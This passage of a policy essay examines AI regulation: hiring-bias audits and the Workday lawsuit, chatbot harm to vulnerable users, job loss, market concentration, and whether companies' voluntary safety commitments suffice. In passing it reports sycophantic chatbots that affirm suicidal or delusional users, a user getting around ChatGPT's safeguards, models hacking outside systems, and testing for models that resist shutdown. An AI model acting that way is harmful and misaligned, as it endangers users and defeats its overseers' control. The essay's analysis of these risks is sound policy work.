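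Wider limits, such as a ban on campaigns using AI to persuade voters, would need evidence from a real election. Researchers could offer a campaign's chatbot to randomly chosen voters and compare them with other voters, using public records to see who voted and surveys to see for whom. Judging by the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, reliably detecting a shift of one percentage point would take about 37,000 people, some fifteen times as many as they had. Platforms would also have to tell researchers how many voters have long political conversations with chatbots.

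If such a trial found that a chatbot moved the vote by two or three points and that campaigns could reach a large part of the electorate with it, legislators would have good grounds to limit its use, starting with chatbots that hide who is paying for them. If the shift was a small fraction of a point, as it is for most campaign advertising, a ban would restrict a lot of lawful speech while providing very little protection. For fake videos, the strongest evidence for limits would be a trial showing that they still change votes after a prompt correction, because the California ruling relied on voters and candidates being able to answer back.

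## Whether existing law covers bias, job loss and harm to users

Laws on discrimination, dangerous products and layoffs existed long before chatbots. If an AI system rejects an applicant because of her race, encourages a suicidal teenager or replaces a junior accountant, a government can write a new law for AI or enforce the ones it already has. People who would regulate uses of AI usually prefer enforcement. People who want the law to protect rights and society reply that the old laws depend on victims being able to see who harmed them and how, which is often impossible when software makes the decision.

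### How a model comes to treat groups differently

A model can learn prejudice from text that people wrote, without anyone programming it in. If that text mostly describes engineers as men, a woman's name can lower the model's estimate of how well she would suit an engineering job. A tool trained on a company's past hiring also learns that company's habits. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

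Deleting names from applications does not fully solve the problem, because other details reveal the same information. A degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, suggests an applicant's race and sex, and dialect can also suggest race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research showing that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters that clean the data remove it disproportionately. In post-training, the programs that score a model's answers also often give this dialect lower scores.

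### What happens when only the name changes

Researchers test for bias by giving a model the same application twice under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. In each of 24,024 pairs of applications, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and the model decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

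GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, about the same gap as a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications found among human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected in post-training and have since moved closer to neutral. These changes only partly solve the problem, since it is just as unlawful to reject a White man because of his name.

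An average gap can also hide how often the name changes a decision. One small Llama model made different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Some of these differences are probably due to instability, since swapping one White name for another might also change a borderline decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in nearly a million AI-written summaries of CVs. The facts stayed much the same whatever the name, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation helped and hurt applicants about equally, so an ordinary audit might miss it.

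Other audits have found the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to suggest a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. The models suggested between 0.98% and 2.82% more on average for the male version, or roughly $590 to $1,690 a year on a $60,000 salary. The versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in name, title and pronouns, so a woman might be an "understanding" people manager where the man was a "technical" lead. Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

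The results conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. A model could be more likely to pick a woman for an interview and still suggest paying her less. Context also affects the results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic detail about the job produced a bias of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

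Audits that change only the name also miss dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. The models rated the writers of standard English as more intelligent, polite and articulate. The difference grew when the models saw both tweets together, as they would when ranking candidates, although this increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. The study used tweets rather than job applications, so the size of the effect in hiring is unknown.

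Together these audits show that bias depends on the model, the instructions and the decision being made. A developer should test the model for bias before release, but passing that test doesn't show that a hiring tool later built on the model is unbiased, so somebody also has to test the tool as the employer uses it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but screens out one group much more than another, when the employer cannot show that the job requires it.

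Federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule to spot disparate impact since 1978. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four fifths, so it counts as evidence of disparate impact. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it predicts who will do the job well, and the applicants can answer that a less discriminatory tool would have worked too.

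The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. If a tool passes 50% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants, the ratio of the pass rates is 96%, but the same two-point gap gives a ratio of only 67% if the rates are 6% and 4%. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap at least as large as the one between 50% and 48% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

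These laws clearly cover AI, but someone has to enforce them. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting a man who was suing the software company Workday, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). A year later President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and the EEOC then closed its open ones. Applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

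### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The judge dismissed his first complaint because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", the law firm Proskauer (2024) reported.

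Mobley tried again, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)). She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claim continue. If the ruling stands, applicants will be able to sue the vendor instead of suing each employer separately.

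More than 15,000 people have since joined the age-discrimination claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them also represent Black, female and disabled applicants. The case could become very large, because Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

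Workday denies discriminating. In November filings, it asked the judge to reject the class action and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers switch on and configure the AI features and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

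This last argument is weaker than it looks because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts cannot show whether AI made rejection more likely. The argument does show that applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether AI scored them. The data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages, so their expert could not check for age bias.

### Colorado's retreat and Europe's delay

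In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. It would have required AI developers and the businesses that used their systems to assess risks and take reasonable steps to protect people from discrimination, but it never took effect. xAI, which makes Grok, sued in April 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement less than three weeks later.

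Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on disclosure. From January 2027, an employer, lender or landlord must give notice that it uses an AI system in its decisions. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to explain the system's role. The applicant can then ask which company made the system, correct false data and request a human review, though only where one is "commercially reasonable".

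In a discrimination case under the new law, the court must also split the fault between the developer and the business according to what each did, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. But a developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to, so if a manager pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot's developer will usually owe the applicant nothing.

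Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before doing so. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, enough to pay for two fifths of one employee's time. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the lawsuit had suspended enforcement of the new law too.

An explanation also gives one person limited help in detecting bias. A woman who learns that a tool gave her 61 out of 100 still does not know whether it gives women lower scores than men. To find out, she needs the pass rates for each group. New York City has required employers to publish such figures since 2023, but in a study of 391 employers by Wright and colleagues (2024), only 18 had posted an audit. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, and outsiders can't check that decision.

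Europe's AI Act would go further. It classes hiring, credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk and requires companies to examine training data for bias, keep records and have people oversee the system. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published in the National Law Review in July, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Meanwhile, Europeans can use ordinary discrimination law and data-protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the restriction can apply to the company that produces the score as well as to the lender.

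Existing law already forbids the harm but gives victims too little information to prove it. The Workday case will help show how serious this problem is. If the plaintiffs obtain the scores and a court rules on whether the tools are fair, general law will have worked, though slowly. If the case fails because nobody can establish who was scored, legislators should require employers to tell applicants about the tool, keep its scores and publish pass rates by group. These requirements would cost much less than the risk management Colorado abandoned. Broader duties would be justified if biased tools remained common even where applicants had this information.

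### How chatbots harm their users

Some people come to rely on a chatbot for company or advice in a crisis. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, so banning AI companions would take something useful from many people.

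The danger comes partly from training. If developers reward replies that users like, a model learns to agree with users, even those who are delusional or suicidal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The company has also said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, the kind that dependent users have.

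OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is a large number of vulnerable people who depend on ChatGPT to respond well. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in any year.

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old mentioned earlier, say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

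### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if the victim never bought it. In most American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a design that ends a conversation about suicide and offers a crisis line. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

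Software companies have often escaped these rules by arguing that they provide a service or publish ideas. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because it held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot's maker can argue that its replies are speech too, and that a user's suicide is the user's own act.

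In the first important ruling on chatbots, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against Character.AI proceed in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself in 2024. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is sensible because a court can require a safer design without deciding which opinions a chatbot may express. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the ruling.

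For products sold after 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of the doubt by treating software, including AI, as a product. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, and lets a court presume a defect if the technical evidence would be too hard for the victim to obtain. In California, since January 2026, a company cannot defend itself by claiming that its AI acted autonomously.

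Lawsuits have already changed some products. OpenAI added parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. But liability covers only the worst cases. Courts rarely award damages for loneliness or wasted years, and the developer of a small foreign app may have no assets to pay them with.

New York and California have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, makes companies look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The chatbot must also remind users every three hours that it is not human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and also requires companies to take measures against showing sexual content to children. It lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. The crisis rules seem worthwhile because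 they cost little and apply before anyone dies. The reminders probably achieve less, since most users already know they are talking to software.

To see whether lawsuits are enough, researchers could pose as vulnerable teenagers and test dozens of chatbots every few months. If small companies' apps improved along with those of the large companies that had been sued, product liability would be working. If only the large companies' apps improved, legislators would have good reason to set minimum safety rules for every companion app. Dependence is harder to measure because it would take a long trial in which researchers, rather than users, decided how much each person chatted.

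### Jobs

The evidence that AI is costing young people jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers ("No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..."). The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen ("Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people"). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November article by Head Topics ("StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline"). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

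These findings are compatible. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 50 graduates a year and cuts this to 40. Its headcount is only 1% lower than it would have been, but graduates have 20% fewer openings. A country can therefore have stable employment and a bad job market for beginners. The cause is harder to establish, because interest rates were rising when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and companies were cutting back anyway. The Canadian result suggests that AI is at most part of the explanation.

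Existing law does little to prevent job loss from AI, mostly by design. An employer may generally replace workers with software, just as it may with machines. Large American employers usually have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since October 2026 those in Connecticut must also say whether AI was involved, as Mills reports. But a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to give notice, and the Stanford and French studies found the change in graduate hiring.

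Rules for models would be a poor remedy for job loss, because no safety test can show how many accountants a model will replace, and the ability that threatens their jobs also makes the model useful. Most proposals therefore concern workers and taxes. Governments could subsidise apprenticeships, pay part of the difference when someone has to take a worse job, or extend unemployment benefits to people who have never had a job. Many countries also tax wages more heavily than software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the effective American tax rate was between 25.5% and 33.5% on labour but about 5% on software and equipment. A company may therefore automate a job even when a person would do it slightly more cheaply before tax.

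These policies would be enough if young people who missed out on jobs exposed to AI soon found others at similar pay. Governments can check this by following the same people through tax records for several years. If unemployment rose faster than training and benefits could respond, and job losses were greatest at the companies that adopted AI fastest, there would be a case for slowing adoption in particular occupations. Even then, limits on how employers use AI would fit the problem better than limits on training AI models.

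### Concentrated economic power

If AI replaces a lot of labour, income will move from wages to whoever owns the models, the chips and the data centres. Few companies own the most advanced of these, and some have stakes in each other. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to the AI companies they back. A cloud company could favour its partner over a rival that needs the same chips.

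Competition law can already address some of the danger of AI companies gaining too much market power. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot. But American competition law punishes unfair conduct rather than size, so a company that came to dominate the economy simply by building the best model would not have broken it. Taxing that company's profits would be the more obvious response.

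Competition authorities can judge whether existing law is enough by watching how easily customers switch between models and whether new developers can get chips. If switching stays easy and prices keep falling, a special law is unnecessary and might protect the leaders by burdening their rivals. If one company used its own models to improve faster than anyone else, a five-year antitrust case would end too late, and regulators would need power to act before the company became dominant.

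## Whether voluntary commitments are enough

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without a law requiring it, such as a promise to test before release whether its models could help someone make bioweapons. Much of what AI developers do about catastrophic risk began as voluntary commitments. A company that breaks one usually suffers only embarrassment, so the value of these commitments depends largely on whether companies keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

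### The case for relying on promises

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April 2026, though no American law required it to. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

Developers also know things about their models that officials don't. A company that discovers a way around its filters can change them the same day, whereas a regulator would first have to hear about the problem. Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that lawmakers have to guess at harms that nobody understands well, and that laws based on bad guesses can last. American environmental reviews, for example, have held up clean-energy projects for years. If companies try a practice voluntarily first, legislators can see whether it works before they make it compulsory.

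Airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations, and the government later built its rules on them. The state laws that require AI safety frameworks likewise built on practices that AI companies had already adopted.

Courts can also turn a voluntary commitment into something like a duty. In a negligence case, they often ask what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for dangerous biological capabilities, one that doesn't will struggle to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, even if it never promised anything. Industry custom is a poor guide when the whole industry is careless, but courts can reject it, as an American appeals court did in 1932 when it held tugboat owners negligent for not carrying radios that few tugs then had. However, a court can rule on negligence only after somebody has been harmed.

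### What became of the White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and mark AI-generated images. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

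Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its weights. Two researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

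The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial described earlier, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that the company had broken it. The companies had not promised to publish most of this evidence, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since thieves could use the information. But the public could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised, and the White House had not arranged for anyone to check.

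Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies that made no images or audio automatically got full marks for watermarking them. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, but they probably would have done that anyway because it is good advertising. Other promises were so vague that almost any effort counted. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The study therefore cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did.

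### Seoul and the safety indexes

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the risk below them.

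The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all produced frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. CSIS counts the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and notes that they include no protection for whistleblowers.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Companies were also sometimes slow to report on their models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

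Two regular scorecards cover what companies do more broadly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academics at Stanford and other universities, grades how much developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, but the researchers had made the test harder, so the drop in scores exaggerates the decline in disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for the same month gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI. The Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but it leaves the grading to a panel of outside experts.

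### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can change a voluntary promise whenever it likes. In 2018, after protests by employees, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that pledge in 2025, citing competition and the state of the world.

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so would not raise the overall risk much, and to announce the change publicly. It also removed persuasion from the severe risks the framework tracks.

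Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped its commitment to do this alone, arguing that stopping would achieve little if less careful companies carried on. The argument is reasonable, but it applies just as well to any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made this one.

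Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and models resisting shutdown to the risks it tests for. Anthropic later promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, because nobody can write one in 2023 that suits the models of 2026. But outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company may withdraw just when keeping it begins to harm the business.

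### Why a careful company may lose

An invented example shows why competition makes promises hard to keep. Companies A and B share a market worth $10 billion a year. Being careful costs a company $1 billion. If both are careful or both rush, they split the market equally, but if only one rushes, it gets $8 billion of sales and the other gets $2 billion. Each company that rushes also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs *both* companies $1.5 billion on average, through lawsuits and lost public trust. Their yearly profits, in billions of dollars, are:

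| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A: 4, B: 4 | A: -0.5, B: 6.5 |
| A rushes | A: 6.5, B: -0.5 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Each company makes $2.5 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and earn $2 billion each, although they would have earned $4 billion each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing also harms everyone else, which the table leaves out, so the result is worse for the public than for the companies.

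Promising to be careful does not change any of these numbers, though a penalty of more than $2.5 billion a year for rushing would. California's frontier law caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's caps them at $3 million even for repeat violations. The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) seem to see their situation similarly. Their statement asks for help in pacing development and describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

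Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can benefit from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the example, this would work if a good reputation brought in customers and researchers worth more than $2.5 billion a year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence of imitation. But the low scores suggest that publishing a similar framework is easier than matching its substance.

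Companies that compete year after year can also hold each other to a promise. If A cheats by rushing, it gains $2.5 billion in the first year. Once B responds by rushing too, A earns $2 billion less in every later year than if both had stayed careful, so by the third year cheating has left it worse off. This works only if B notices the cheating, which is a good argument for independent evaluators inside every company. The race must also go on for years. If a company expects self-improving AI to give it a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation will not deter it.

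### The six-week delay

Voluntary commitments were tested in November 2026, when Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developers' intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

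Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the company's six-week delay in starting a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay, so it can use better methods when the run starts.

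This forecast depends on a model of how fast AI will improve itself, and nobody can yet check that model. It also measures something that was not Anthropic's main purpose in delaying. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it. Outsiders need evidence about the company's security to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

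Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. If Anthropic kept doing this while AI took over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so this is not independent confirmation. Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he wrote that Anthropic was offering to slow down to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

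The episode is modest evidence in favour of voluntary practice. The company was under heavy competitive pressure and its shares had been trading for less than two weeks, but it chose to wait when nobody required it to. However, it had given up its promise to stop when necessary nine months earlier, and nobody outside the company can make it wait beyond January if the security still isn't good enough.

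### Resignations

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company is keeping its promises. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, from Digital Market Reports, includes OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

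Two resignations cannot show how a company with thousands of employees behaves, but a New York Times report offers more specific evidence. It found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would have a stronger reason to improve, because Amodei's race to the top depends on researchers choosing careful employers. But the companies would also lose the employees most likely to object to a broken promise.

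### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

The companies in the example could escape their dilemma by agreeing to be careful together. Amodei proposed something like this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. By the evening of the same day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

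Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. The Associated Press reported that they called this public support an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products because such agreements usually harm customers. The subscribers will need to show an actual agreement, since American courts do not infer one merely because companies say or do similar things. The suit may well fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint slowdown in detail.

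Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about attacks. An agreement among companies to limit the speed of development is much closer to what the law forbids. A statute that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

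### What Washington did after Mythos

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements until Mythos appeared. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the White House was studying an order requiring such models to be "proven safe" before release. But the order Trump signed in June 2026 only invited companies to give the government early access for testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

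These agreements are more useful than the 2023 promises because government experts can examine a model themselves. In Wang and colleagues' study, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned credit for sharing information with the government. But a company can decline to take part, and the order does not require it to act on what the testers find.

On 12 June the government also used compulsion when it issued the export directive that kept Mythos and Fable from anyone who was not a US citizen. Parekh recounts that Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's too. The administration would not require a safety test, yet it was willing to interrupt a company's business almost overnight. Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law because they do not set out what a developer must do to make a model safe.

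After the summer's hacking incidents, the White House returned to promises. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
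2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including auditors, but the auditors report to each company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

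The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued four of them or their affiliates for allegedly coordinating. The president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

Congress may now go further because Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Trump could still resist a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei, who heads the company that has relied most on setting an example, no longer thinks that is enough. In the November essay he asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model is used to help improve its successors. He would let the government block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases.

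### Which risks companies would reduce anyway

Companies have good reasons of their own to prevent harms that their customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes a client's files, the client may cancel the contract and tell others. Promises about reliability or the privacy of business data are therefore fairly believable, at least where buyers can compare products.

A company has less incentive to prevent harm when the victims are not its customers. The women whose photographs Grok altered were often not its users, and X limited the feature only after a public outcry. The maker of a companion app may even have an incentive to encourage dependence, because a user who depends on the chatbot is likely to keep paying for it.

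A developer has its own reason to protect its model's weights, which are among its most valuable possessions and which it wants to keep from rivals. But if criminals use a stolen copy to attack hospitals, most of the loss falls on the hospitals, so the developer will tend to buy less security than the public needs. Anthropic decided in the autumn that its next model required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

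Voluntary commitments are least dependable for the risks where a mistake would do the most harm. A company cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes, and its restraint may achieve little if a rival carries on. There is still a real motive for care, because executives do not want to die in a catastrophe any more than other people do, and many AI researchers chose their jobs because they worry about one.

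### What record would show that pledges suffice

A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that voluntary commitments are enough. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be a 94% chance of getting through three years without one. A better test is whether companies keep their commitments when doing so becomes expensive.

The most convincing evidence that voluntary commitments work would be a company that found a dangerous ability in a finished model, withheld it for several months while a rival released a similar model, and did not rewrite its framework in the meantime. One such case would show that a company can keep its pledge under competitive pressure. To rely on pledges, a government would need to see every frontier developer behave this way over several generations of models, because a single careless company can cause the disaster the others avoided.

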